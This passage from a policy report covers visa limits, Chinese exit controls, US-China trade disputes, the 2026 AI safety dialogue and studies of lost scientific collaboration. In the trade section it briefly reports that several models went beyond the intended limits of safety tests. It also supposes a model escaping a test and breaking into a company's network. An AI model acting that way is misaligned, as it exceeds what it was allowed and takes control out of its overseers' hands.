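Government laboratories have their own rules for foreign researchers, even those with visas. In February 2026, Boulder Reporting Lab, a local news site in Colorado, reported new limits at NIST, which houses CAISI. Foreign graduate students and postdoctoral researchers could have access to its laboratories for two years, with a possible third, and the acting director had to approve each agreement personally. Physics Today's *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens* (2026) reported that the limit applied retroactively, so people who had been there for years were looking for new jobs. An American doctorate often takes five years or more, so a student could lose access halfway through.

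In its first public statement, NIST defended the policy as a way to safeguard American science, according to Boulder Reporting Lab. In a letter to the agency, House Science Committee Democrats (2026) objected that the change would also make it harder for companies to work with NIST in fields that rely on foreign talent. They asked for a reply by 25 February and received none. On 6 March, Boulder Reporting Lab reported, acting director Craig Burkhardt told researchers in an email that there was no ban on any nationality, "nor any mandated time limit or cap". A month earlier, the head of one of NIST's laboratories had confirmed the three-year limit at a staff meeting. The cap seems to have been dropped, but one email is not enough assurance for a foreign researcher planning a four-year project.

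NIST depends unusually heavily on outsiders. Physics Today (2026) reports 3,200 visiting associates at its Maryland headquarters, more than the 2,800 employees, though many of the associates are presumably American. The loudest complaints came from physicists who work on quantum technology and precision measurement. CAISI is small, so the cap probably had little direct effect on it, but a long-term cap could still stop it from hosting a foreign specialist long enough to build and repeat a difficult test.

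The Energy Department's laboratories are stricter. In December 2024 Congress restricted access by citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea to the three laboratories that work on nuclear weapons. Rubio, then a senator, had wanted similar limits at all 17 of the department's laboratories. The American Institute of Physics reports that Congress rejected this but updated the screening of foreign visitors at all of them. At Berkeley Lab, for example, a visitor from a "sensitive" country needs the department's approval before arriving, while other foreigners need only submit their details. The department's nuclear specialists help AI companies check whether their models reveal weapons information. Few people would argue for opening that work to Chinese visitors, but the same laboratories also do plenty of unclassified computing research.

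### The conference trip

Visa problems kept researchers from conferences long before Trump's second term, and not only in the US. When NeurIPS met in Montreal in 2018, dozens of researchers from Black in AI, a group that runs a workshop there, couldn't get Canadian visas in time. The next year, when the conference was in Vancouver, the BBC reported that Canada had refused visas to more than a dozen African AI researchers. Officials often doubted that the applicants would go home. ICLR, another large machine learning conference, chose Addis Ababa for 2020 partly to avoid such refusals. The pandemic forced that meeting online, but ICLR met in Rwanda in 2023.

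In 2025 NeurIPS added a second official site in Mexico City alongside its main one in San Diego. The organisers cited growing attendance and difficulty getting visas. European researchers also set up a meeting in Copenhagen, with the organisers' endorsement, where authors could present papers that NeurIPS had accepted.

Mexico City had an advantage as a site for some people who already lived in the US. Under a long-standing American rule, most foreigners with legal status can visit Mexico for up to 30 days and return on an expired visa. A Chinese doctoral student at Stanford whose visa had expired could therefore attend without risking her degree. A colleague coming from Beijing gained less, because Chinese citizens without an American visa generally need a Mexican one.

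Sydney, the main site in 2026, is outside the American travel bans, but the rule for short trips to Mexico doesn't apply there. The Stanford student would need a new American visa to come back, and since September 2025 she has generally had to apply for it in her country of citizenship or residence. She would probably go to the satellite meeting in Atlanta instead. More sites let more people attend, but splitting the conference by passport defeats part of its purpose, because a student in Atlanta can't meet a colleague in Sydney in person.

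These cases come from general AI conferences, where safety is one topic among many. Safety fellowships and small workshops rarely publish how many of the people they accepted failed to get a visa, so the loss to the field is hard to estimate. A three-month fellowship is especially vulnerable because a three-month security check would take up the whole programme.

### Permission to leave China

A Chinese researcher with a foreign visa may also need her own government's permission to travel. On 26 May 2026, Bloomberg reported that China had begun to require official approval for foreign trips by some AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek (full story in ThePrint, *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent*, 2026). Those affected include founders, executives and researchers. Officials choose whom to restrict based on how important each person seems to the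 country, as well as on rank and employer.

China had long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, state company executives and prominent university researchers, but extending the practice to private firms was new. Some private AI engineers had previously needed to report their trips, but not necessarily to get approval. In 2025, according to the Wall Street Journal, the authorities had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid the US, without banning visits outright. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous and couldn't say how many people the new rule covered, and China's industry ministry did not respond.

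黃 (2026) reports in *怕都跑去美國？*, a Taiwanese summary of a second Bloomberg report, that by late September the spouses and children of some AI and semiconductor executives also needed approval, even for short trips. Officials presumably worry that an executive whose family is already in California will not come back. According to the report, the requirement isn't a blanket ban and may not apply to the families of everyone on the list.

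A separate regulation, in force since 15 September, lets the commerce ministry and other departments bar Chinese citizens from leaving the country if they have broken rules on export control or technology trade in a way that "may endanger" industrial or technological security. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) provides the Chinese text with a translation. Other exit bans in the same article last from six months to three years, but this one has no stated limit. The authorities must normally explain the ban in writing, but they need not tell the person if doing so could affect national security.

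Nobody knows yet how China will use this power. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore said outsiders would find out only from actual cases, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Hamamoto (2026), in *China Will Restrict Exit for Technology Cases from September 15*, looked for cases on behalf of a Japanese compliance company and by 6 November had found none, nor any detailed rules for applying the power. The wording of the rule alone could make people careful. An Alibaba researcher who wants to send an unpublished safety method to a colleague in London now has to consider whether China counts it as a technology export, because she could lose the right to travel if she gets it wrong.

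For safety work, the approval list is the more immediate problem. The people China considers most important to its AI industry are often the ones foreign safety researchers most need to meet, because they know how the leading Chinese models work and can change them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, turned down an invitation to the Paris AI summit in February 2025, though it isn't clear that officials told him to. The International Dialogues on AI Safety held their first four meetings in England, Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Organisers can avoid Chinese exit controls by choosing Beijing or Shanghai again, but Western participants then have to travel, and some American academics are already nervous about giving talks in China.

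The policy may also backfire on China. ThePrint's article notes that ambitious engineers may go abroad earlier in their careers, before they are important enough to be put on the list. Someone who would have spent a year in London and returned might leave for good instead.

### Whom the screening catches

The fear of espionage has some basis. Proclamation 10043 accuses China of using some graduate students and researchers as "non-traditional collectors of intellectual property", and American courts have convicted a few people who fit the description. Ji Chaoqun, who came to Chicago on a student visa in 2013, was sentenced to eight years in prison in 2023 after a jury found that he had acted as an agent for China's Ministry of State Security. Officials who screen applicants can't know what they intend, but can check whether they hold a degree from a university that designs missiles.

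Where someone studied is a poor guide to what they will do. The proclamation treats a weapons engineer and someone who studied machine learning at the same university at 18 in much the same way, unless officials exempt the field. It also applies only to student and exchange visas. A Beihang graduate barred from a doctorate in California could still enter on an H-1B visa and work at an AI company, where she might see far more valuable secrets than in a university seminar. Export controls would cover some of what she saw there.

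Screening at the border can miss theft that begins years later, as Linwei Ding's case shows. Google hired Ding, a Chinese software engineer, in 2019, and three years later he began copying its confidential files on AI computing systems. A jury convicted him of economic espionage in January 2026. A consular officer could hardly have predicted the theft, but a company that monitors who copies its files has a chance of catching it.

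Nobody can know how many of the thousands refused under the proclamation would have passed anything useful to the Chinese military, because nobody can observe what a refused student would have done. Defenders of broad screening can fairly reply that prosecutions also miss spies who were never caught. But a doctoral student who works on published safety research has little to steal, and if she stays in China, she may use her skills to make Chinese models more capable instead. For open research, the rule probably does more harm than good. Laboratories can control access to unreleased models and weapons tests more effectively than immigration officials can.

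Some delays also come from a lack of staff and have no security benefit. In 2003, American security checks on foreign scientists took an average of 67 days. According to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, the government had cut this to about 15 days by late 2004 by improving its procedures and the computer links between agencies. With the average wait, a researcher whose conference was six weeks away would have missed it before these changes but not after, even though the check was the same.

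### What can move online

Researchers can replace much of the lost exchange online. They can give talks, review drafts, supervise students and write papers by video, though the time difference between San Francisco and Beijing is 15 or 16 hours. They can also run the same tests on an open-weight model in two countries and compare the results. For someone who would have flown 12 hours to present a poster, a video call may even be better.

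Starting something new is harder remotely. *Virtual communication curbs creative idea generation* (Brucks and Levav, 2022) asked 602 people to think of uses for ordinary products in pairs, either in the same room or by video. The pairs on video produced fewer ideas but were no worse at picking the best one. Strangers thinking of uses for a frisbee are doing a very different task from experts planning a safety test. Still, the result fits the usual advice to meet in person at the start of a project, when a visa refusal hurts most, and do the later work remotely.

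Some work can't be done online. A developer may let outsiders examine an unreleased model only on its own premises, and a government laboratory won't put a classified weapons test on a video call. Export controls also cover what people show on a shared screen, so moving online doesn't avoid them.

Trust is hard to build on a recorded call. A Chinese engineer may admit over dinner that her company skipped a safety test, but she is unlikely to say so on a platform that either government might be monitoring. Unofficial meetings between rivals exist largely to allow such conversations. If the engineer can't get a visa or permission to leave China, her foreign colleagues will have to rely on what her company publishes.

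## Chip controls, tariffs and sanctions threats: how trade disputes reach AI safety talks

Governments can sometimes share information that an engineer wouldn't risk sharing on a recorded call. In 2026, American and Chinese officials resumed talks on AI risks and agreed to warn each other of serious incidents. This happened during a trade dispute, and some of the same officials handled both the AI talks and the dispute.

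Trade disputes can interfere with AI safety work in three ways. First, a government may suspend safety talks in retaliation for something unrelated, as China did with arms control in July 2024, when it broke off consultations over American weapons sales to Taiwan. Talks about shared dangers are a convenient target because a government loses little by cancelling a meeting and the other side notices at once. Second, a government may agree to discuss AI risks only in return for concessions such as lower tariffs. Third, chip controls can leave the other side without enough computing power for safety work, even when nobody intends this and the diplomats are on good terms.

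### From Beijing to Washington

The two governments had discussed AI before, in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans must always control nuclear weapons, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). President Trump and Xi agreed to resume official talks on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced the agreement on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

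The ministry gave no date. Soon afterwards, *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, noted that the US had issued no similar statement. Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026) reported that the leaders signed nothing on AI and that the US trade representative said chip controls hadn't come up.

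Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking, had made the subject urgent. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that China at first treated the model's abilities as American hype or a pretext for denying China access. It later worried that American companies would build such tools, keep them from China and leave Chinese telecoms and infrastructure exposed. In her view, this gave China a real incentive to support common practices on misuse, cyberattacks and crisis communication.

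Relations over AI worsened in July, when Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, was accused of distilling an Anthropic model and the Treasury threatened sanctions. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though Anthropic's terms restrict using its models to build competitors. Reuters later reported that Chinese officials had defended it in talks that month as a standard technique. An American official told Reuters that the US government saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

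On 8 September three US security agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web. American companies can learn from such an advisory whom the government distrusts, even though it doesn't ban anything.

Sanctions could have done far more damage to safety work. If the Treasury had put Moonshot on the SDN list, Americans probably couldn't have helped it fix a dangerous flaw. Moonshot would benefit from such help. Its Kimi K3 was among several models that went beyond the intended limits of safety tests that summer, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models had done the same. But the Treasury seems not to have carried out its threat. The reported outcomes of the September summit don't include sanctions over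 distillation, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent didn't mention them after the November summit.

The first session of the new dialogue took place less than two weeks after the September advisory. China's commerce ministry said that the two sides had held it in the United States during their eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The same round also covered tariff cuts and an extension of the trade truce, so AI safety did not get a separate negotiation.

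After Xi came to Washington for a summit on 24 September, the White House announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. The official fact sheet, quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), promised another exchange by November. This time both governments committed themselves publicly. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed the channel and the November dialogue in a one-page statement with few details.

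The channel could be useful after an incident like those of the summer. If a Chinese model escaped from a test and broke into an American company's network, American officials might take it for an attack by the Chinese state, and a quick explanation could prevent a dangerous response. But the American fact sheet's sentence on the channel doesn't define "incident". A company whose model escapes also has good reason to keep quiet, and its government can't report an escape it doesn't know about.

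### The chip rule and the Shenzhen summit

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York what he expected from the next summit, in Shenzhen, China. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports him saying that the dialogue would include sharing testing methods. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes him more specifically on exchanging best practices for testing advanced models "before their release". This was the part of the agenda closest to safety researchers' work. It could begin with methods that AISI and the international network have already published, and wouldn't require either country to hand over a model.

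Six days later the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls. The new rule limits what Americans may export to any data centre that rents out "significant volumes" of computing power to firms from countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, Iran and Russia. It is meant to close a loophole, since a Chinese company that can't buy an advanced chip may still be able to rent one in another country. ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), which relays CNN's reporting, says the Commerce Department had resisted the rule for some time while Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the trade representative pushed for it. Commerce said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Bessent was therefore promoting safety talks with China while his own department helped draft new restrictions on it.

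China still went ahead with the summit. On the day of the chip rule, a reporter asked its foreign ministry whether an AI declaration signed by the US and nine other countries would affect the meeting. Yicai reported that the spokeswoman, Mao Ning, criticised "closed, exclusive" groups but said the two sides were still in contact about the summit. Trump and Xi met on 19 November and were warm to each other in public, but their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

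The next day Bessent said that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. His remarks in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) give two versions of the agreement, one covering "any military decisions" and the other only a "major military operation". The narrower version would allow an army to let a drone choose a target by itself, provided a person had launched the operation, but the broader version would not.

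The Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control, while Trump wanted more cooperation on "super intelligence", energy and farm products. It doesn't mention a military agreement. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week after the summit, neither side had explained how the military understanding would work.

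In 2026 the talks publicly produced a standing dialogue, an agreement to set up an incident channel and a loosely worded principle about military AI. None of these gives a researcher access to a model, test data or a foreign colleague. Neither side reported the exchange of testing methods among the results from Shenzhen, though officials may have discussed it privately or left it for a later session.

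### Whether trade pressure helped or hurt

China kept talking despite the sanctions threat in July, the advisory in September and the chip rule in November. On 28 September, three weeks after the advisory, its foreign ministry said it was willing to continue exchanges through the AI dialogue, according to Xinhua. But China may not have finished responding to the chip rule. CNN reported that some American officials expected it to wait until Trump had gone home before retaliating.

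It is harder to tell whether the pressure delayed anything. Four months passed between the agreement in Beijing and the first session. The distillation dispute flared up in that time, but so did many other disagreements, and Washington had been slow even to confirm that it wanted a dialogue. Governments often take months to arrange new talks even when they are not quarreling, so the gap alone is weak evidence that the dispute caused a delay.

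The trade dispute helped in one respect, by creating a series of meetings between senior officials of the two governments, with AI safety on the agenda. But the safety dialogue now depends on the trade talks. The September summit extended the trade truce by only two months, and the truce's future may depend on a meeting between Trump and Xi at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If the truce collapses, officials may have no meeting at which to discuss AI incidents. A separate schedule for the AI dialogue would remove much of that risk and have almost no drawbacks.

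Good relations can also hold back restrictions. The Commerce Department had delayed designating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major buyer of Nvidia chips, as a national security threat. Trump defended the delay, saying that acting sooner might have caused a "blow-up with China". Chinese officials can conclude that a friendly summit can help hold off chip restrictions. That gives them a reason to continue the safety talks, but not necessarily to contribute anything useful to them.

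The rivalry probably had its biggest effect on what the two sides were willing to discuss. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, and that he warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation. A president who believes that whoever wins AI "wins" can agree to a hotline, but he can hardly agree to delay a powerful model until both countries have tested it. The talks did succeed by the modest standard that Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University described to the Associated Press, in a story ABC News republished before the September summit. Sacks said that a formal agreement might be close to impossible, but that the leaders could still create political space by acknowledging the risks to both countries.

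### Computing power for Chinese safety work

American controls are only part of the reason Chinese AI companies are short of computing power. Washington has cleared about ten of these companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, to buy Nvidia's H200, the best chip that China may buy under licence. Each may buy up to 75,000, or about 750,000 in all. Stan reports that very few had arrived by July and that Chinese customs was still blocking them in September. After Shenzhen, Bessent said there were few orders because China was trying to build its own chips.

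According to Lee, China's leading AI companies want the chips, especially for work that Chinese hardware can't yet do well, while security officials fear depending on an American supplier. If the officials prevail, loosening the American rules would do little to help a safety team in Beijing.

A chip shortage affects some safety research much more than other safety research. Testing a finished model can take little computing power, so a Chinese university with a modest cluster can put thousands of questions to an open-weight model. Research that involves retraining a large model many times, for example to find out whether a safeguard survives further training, needs far more. Inside a company, this research also competes with the next product for chips. When chips are scarce, managers will be tempted to put the product first, but outsiders can rarely see these decisions and so can't say how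 much safety research Chinese companies have dropped.

The November rule could also affect researchers it wasn't written for. Its threshold of "significant volumes" suggests that the US is worried about large companies, not a doctoral student renting a few chips in Singapore for a month. But a data-centre operator that misjudges the threshold could lose its supply of American chips, so its safest course would be to turn away every Chinese customer, much as NeurIPS found it simplest to turn away everyone in a search tool. A stated allowance for small research accounts would give operators a reason to accept them.

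Defenders of chip controls can reply that a shortage also slows the development of dangerous models, so there is less to test. This argument works only if the shortage slows capabilities at least as much as it slows safety research. Scarcity also makes distillation more attractive, because copying a strong model's answers takes less computing power than reaching the same level independently. The chip controls may therefore be worsening the distillation dispute, which makes American companies warier of giving any Chinese researcher an account.

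### Pressure on allies

The US has used trade pressure on its safety partners too. In September 2025 it signed the Tech Prosperity Deal with Britain, a memorandum covering AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. Under its AI section, AISI and CAISI were to work more closely on measuring what advanced models can do and exchange staff. Washington suspended the deal in December 2025 because it wanted more from Britain in wider trade talks, where the disputes included food standards. The testing bodies' plans were part of the suspended deal, although the dispute was not about AI safety.

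AISI kept testing models after the suspension and published its evaluation of Mythos Preview four months later, in April 2026. It lost access to American models that September, but the reported cause was a White House security request, not the dispute over food. AISI's access depends mainly on its relations with the developers, which a trade negotiator can't easily disrupt. The staff exchange was more vulnerable because it needed both governments to take part, and the memorandum wasn't binding, so Britain couldn't enforce it.

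In December 2025, days after the US stalled the Tech Prosperity Deal, the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the country over what Rubio described as efforts to make American platforms censor speech. The best known was Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner and one of the main figures behind the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The other four worked for groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation.

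None of the five tests AI models, so safety research loses almost nothing directly. But Breton, as a commissioner, also helped bring about the AI Act, which the EU's AI Office now enforces against American developers. An AI Office official who asks a company in San Francisco for access to an unreleased model may wonder whether a strict decision could one day lead the US to deny them a visa. The EU needs such officials to visit laboratories and meet American testers, and some may become more cautious even if no one threatens them.

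### The case for pressure

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends chip controls as part of a plan to gain time. His September essay called for slower AI development so that safety research could catch up. He wanted the US to slow China as well, but wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". The controls and the cooperation are compatible, because a country with a long lead can stop to test a model without being overtaken.

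However, controls meant to gain time are of little use in bargaining, because the US can't offer to lift them without giving up that time. Negotiators who want leverage need restrictions they are prepared to drop, and the more often the US drops one, the less China will believe that the others are about security.

The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, according to ABC News. China has an understandable objection, since under Amodei's plan it would agree to slow down while it was behind, and the US would make sure it stayed behind. China might still accept if it feared an AI disaster more than second place, but that would take a good deal of trust. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, was more encouraging, telling a defence conference in Beijing that the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI because the need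 for cooperation was growing.

Bessent argues that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Lee's account of Mythos partly supports him, since it describes China becoming more interested in common rules once an American company had a hacking tool that China lacked. The model itself impressed Chinese officials, but there is less evidence that the threat of sanctions over distillation achieved anything, since none of the announced results of the two later summits concerned distillation.

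Paul Triolo, also of the Asia Society, thinks that both countries have overused their hold on supply chains. He writes in DigiChina that escalating to force a settlement has become a "dead end", because every control invites retaliation. China's restrictions on rare earths, for example, followed the American tariffs of 2025. Triolo suggests that Washington consider bringing China under a "protective umbrella" for defensive uses of advanced AI, so that China could strengthen its critical infrastructure. That would be difficult, because a model that finds flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker, and American officials had cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models in June out of a similar fear.

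Some people who have enforced export controls also favour dialogue with China on AI. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, described dialogue as "self-preservation". She argued that it shows the US where Chinese AI is going and where it is vulnerable. Her argument may persuade hawks in Washington, but she also spoke of exploiting those vulnerabilities, and Chinese officials also read the South China Morning Post, where her remarks appeared. A delegation that suspects the other side of collecting intelligence will probably describe its safety failures in very general terms.

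Events in 2026 fit Amodei's view better than the case for threats. The US kept and even tightened its chip controls, and the talks continued. But this is one year's evidence, from a time when both presidents wanted friendly summits, and the pattern may not hold under leaders who don't.

### Talks outside government

Unofficial dialogues have been steadier. In these meetings, often called Track 2, scholars, scientists and retired officials talk without committing their governments. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution began a dialogue on AI in October 2019 and had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Xiao and colleagues, who are members of the Chinese team. The dialogue therefore continued through the pandemic, two changes of party in the White House and the tariff war of 2025.

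The two institutions have published three reports on terminology alone. This work is useful because, as the two versions of the Shenzhen agreement show, officials can't check whether a human is "involved" in a military decision until they agree on what the word means. Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua centre's deputy director, writes that unofficial dialogues between the two countries have also covered loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and biological risks. Her colleague Sun Chenghao suggests using these dialogues to work out which weapons besides nuclear ones should always remain under human control.

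Xiao warns that if governments treat every advance in AI as a loss for the other side, cooperation on safety will become politically difficult just when they most need it. Her centre already faces this problem because it is on the Pentagon research list.

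## How much collaboration has been lost: what the studies measure

Economists and other social scientists have measured how worsening US-China relations have affected science. They found moderate losses on both sides, mostly in medicine, physics and chemistry. None of their studies isolates AI safety research, so anyone estimating the loss there has to extrapolate from other fields.

Most of the studies cover the years around 2018. In August of that year the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, called on universities to investigate undisclosed foreign funding. In November the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage. According to *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024), the initiative brought only 77 cases before the department ended it in 2022. Many of the accused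 were scientists who had not disclosed Chinese jobs or income.

### From counting papers to estimating a loss

The simplest method is to count papers with authors in both the United States and China. *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, from the Australian security think tank ASPI, dates the peak of the two countries' joint research on critical technologies to 2019. Counting papers can't show whether an American policy, the pandemic or something else caused the decline that followed.

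The better studies therefore compare researchers whom the policy affected with similar researchers whom it didn't, before and after it took effect. Economists call this difference-in-differences. In an invented example, American scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues each published 10 papers a year before 2018 and 11 afterwards, while those who had worked only with colleagues from other foreign countries went from 8 to 10. The first group's output rose, but by one paper a year less than the second group's.

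| Invented example: papers per scientist per year | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had worked with China | 10 | 11 | +1 |
| Had worked only with other countries | 8 | 10 | +2 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −1 |

If the first group had also gained two papers, its members would have published 12 a year. They published 11, so the estimated loss is one paper each, or about 8% of 12.

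The method assumes that without the policy both groups would have changed by the same amount. Researchers can check whether the groups changed together in earlier years. If they did, the assumption is more believable, but that doesn't prove it. The method also measures only the difference between the groups. If an agency takes a grant from a scientist with Chinese ties and gives it to one in the comparison group, the method counts both the first scientist's loss and the second one's gain as damage, although total funding hasn't changed.

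### American scientists with Chinese co-authors

Jia, Roberts and colleagues studied the NIH investigations in *The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science* (2022). They compared life scientists in the US who had co-authored papers with someone in China to those whose foreign co-authors all worked elsewhere. After 2018, the first group's output of medical papers fell by only 2.1% relative to the second, but citations of those papers fell by 10.1%. The gap had already opened in 2019, before the pandemic, and was wider in fields where US and Chinese scientists had collaborated most.

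These scientists were publishing almost as much as before, but other researchers made less use of the results. Interviews with 12 scientists suggest why. Some had lost access to laboratories and machines in China, or to the graduate students their Chinese partners used to send. Several had changed topics. Two had lost their NIH funding for years, and one of them had almost completely shut down the laboratory.

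Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, since a Chinese co-author also brings Chinese readers. Part of the 10% drop may therefore come from less publicity rather than worse science, but the interviews make it unlikely that publicity explains the whole drop.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, looked at grants across science and engineering. After 2018, scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues received 17.5% less federal money per year than the comparison group's record would predict. They were also more likely to give up research. By the end of 2021, 92% were still publishing, compared with 95% of the others.

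Many of these scientists moved to new topics, which on average protected some of their funding. Moving didn't help scientists who were younger, of Asian descent, or in the most sensitive fields, such as nanotechnology and digital hardware. The 17.5% figure probably overstates the loss to American science as a whole, because a federal grant that one applicant loses usually goes to another. It better reflects what a professor risks by working with China, which helps explain why one might drop a joint safety project that no law forbids.

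### Researchers in China

Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Isolation?*, compared researchers in China who had relied heavily on American co-authors with those who had relied on Europeans. After 2018 the first group's citations fell by 6% and its papers in top journals by 9%, while its total output fell by only about 1%. The declines were largest for the most cited researchers and for those in fields that Americans dominate.

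The affected researchers found new co-authors outside the US, but with weaker citation records than the Americans they replaced. The total loss of top-journal papers was about four times what the Americans' share of the authorship would predict. If one of a paper's four authors is American and leaves, the typical loss is closer to the whole paper than to a quarter of it.

Aghion and colleagues also roughly estimate that Chinese researchers would have published about 72,000 top-journal papers in 2021, instead of 60,000, if the collaborations had not been lost. They put the loss across all Chinese papers at only 4%. The 72,000 figure depends on applying the results for one group to the whole country, and Li and Wang (2024), using a similar study design, found a considerably smaller effect on each researcher.

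Flynn and colleagues found no significant fall in the output of researchers in China who relied on American science. This is compatible with a loss of collaboration, because they defined reliance by whose papers a researcher cited, not by whom the researcher wrote with. A chemist in Wuhan can keep reading American papers after losing an American co-author. Their data also stop in 2019, when many joint projects begun before the investigations were still producing papers.

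### Students and fear

The losses were clearer among people of Chinese origin in the US. Flynn and colleagues used online CVs and publication records, inferring ethnicity from names. After 2016, students with Chinese names became 15% less likely to start a doctorate in the US, relative to other students. The fall was larger for graduates of top-ranked universities. Those who did study in the US were 4% less likely to take their first job there. Established researchers with Chinese names published 8% to 11% less than similar colleagues, depending on the measure, and were 10% more likely to stop publishing.

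Flynn and colleagues estimate that about 5,760 Chinese students stayed away from American doctoral programmes between 2016 and 2019. Most seem to have studied abroad anyway, since enrolment rose in other English-speaking countries. This matters for AI safety because a student who chooses Oxford over Stanford can still spend a career in the field.

The decline began two years before the China Initiative. It also affected researchers with no professional ties to China, including some who were probably born in the US, and student enrolment fell more in Republican-leaning states. Flynn and colleagues conclude that perceived hostility explains the pattern better than formal rules do. If they are right, an exemption for safety research would remove only some of the obstacles, because researchers could still perceive hostility. But the data end before the 2020 proclamation that barred many Chinese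 graduate students, so they are of little use for estimating how much today's visa rules add to the decline.

*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) surveyed Chinese-origin scientists in the US and found that most felt the chilling effect of possible investigations, although an overwhelming majority wanted to contribute to American leadership in science. Some were considering avoiding federal grants, especially in engineering and computer science. Junior faculty and federal grant holders were the most inclined to consider leaving the country.

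A 2021 survey by Lee and Li, which Aghion and colleagues cite, asked 1,949 researchers at leading American universities what they had done, which can differ from what people say they are considering. Of the scientists who had recently done research involving China, 16% had ended or suspended a collaboration earlier than planned. The most common reason was to keep their distance because of the China Initiative.

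*Geopolitics in the Evaluation of International Scientific Collaboration* (Furnas, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that gives more direct evidence. American policymakers and scientists evaluated research proposals that were identical except for where a key partner worked. Both groups were less willing to support a proposal with a partner in China than one with a partner in Germany, and more inclined to attach strict conditions. Scientists of Asian descent reacted the same way. Reviewers would probably be just as reluctant to support an AI safety project with a partner in China, even before lawyers checked it against export controls.

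| Study | Groups compared | Years | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 35,140 US life scientists with Chinese co-authors; 78,086 with other foreign co-authors | 2015–2021 | Medical papers down 2.1%, their citations down 10.1% |
| Li and colleagues | 6,926 US scientists with Chinese co-authors; 13,685 with other foreign co-authors | 2014–2023 | Federal funding down 17.5% |
| Aghion and colleagues | 23,662 researchers in China reliant on US co-authors; 17,858 reliant on Europeans | 2013–2021 | Citations down 6%, top-journal papers down 9% |
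| Flynn and colleagues, students | 129,223 doctoral students, with and without Chinese names | 2008–2019 | US doctoral entry down 15% |
| Flynn and colleagues, researchers | 45,177 US researchers with Chinese names; 228,139 others | 2013–2019 | Output down 8% to 11% |

These estimates can't be attributed to any one rule. Aghion and colleagues, for example, treat everything the Trump administration did to research ties in 2018 as a single shock. The estimates also don't show what happens to a university's research after BIS adds the university to the Entity List.

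They also shouldn't be applied to Russia or Iran. Sanctions on a whole country, or a formal break such as CERN's with Russia, can end projects that suspicion alone might only have slowed. The losses there could be much larger, or smaller if there was less joint work to begin with.

### Joint papers on AI

Collaboration between American and Chinese AI researchers started at a high level. MERICS cites a database that lists 64,325 AI papers they co-authored from 2010 to 2021, nearly three times as many as Americans wrote with British colleagues, the next most productive pairing.

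It is less clear whether the number has fallen. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years and told The Wire China that the US–Chinese partnership in AI peaked in 2019. But when ETO, a research data project at Georgetown University, reported a 5% drop in joint US–Chinese papers across all fields in 2021, it treated AI as an exception.

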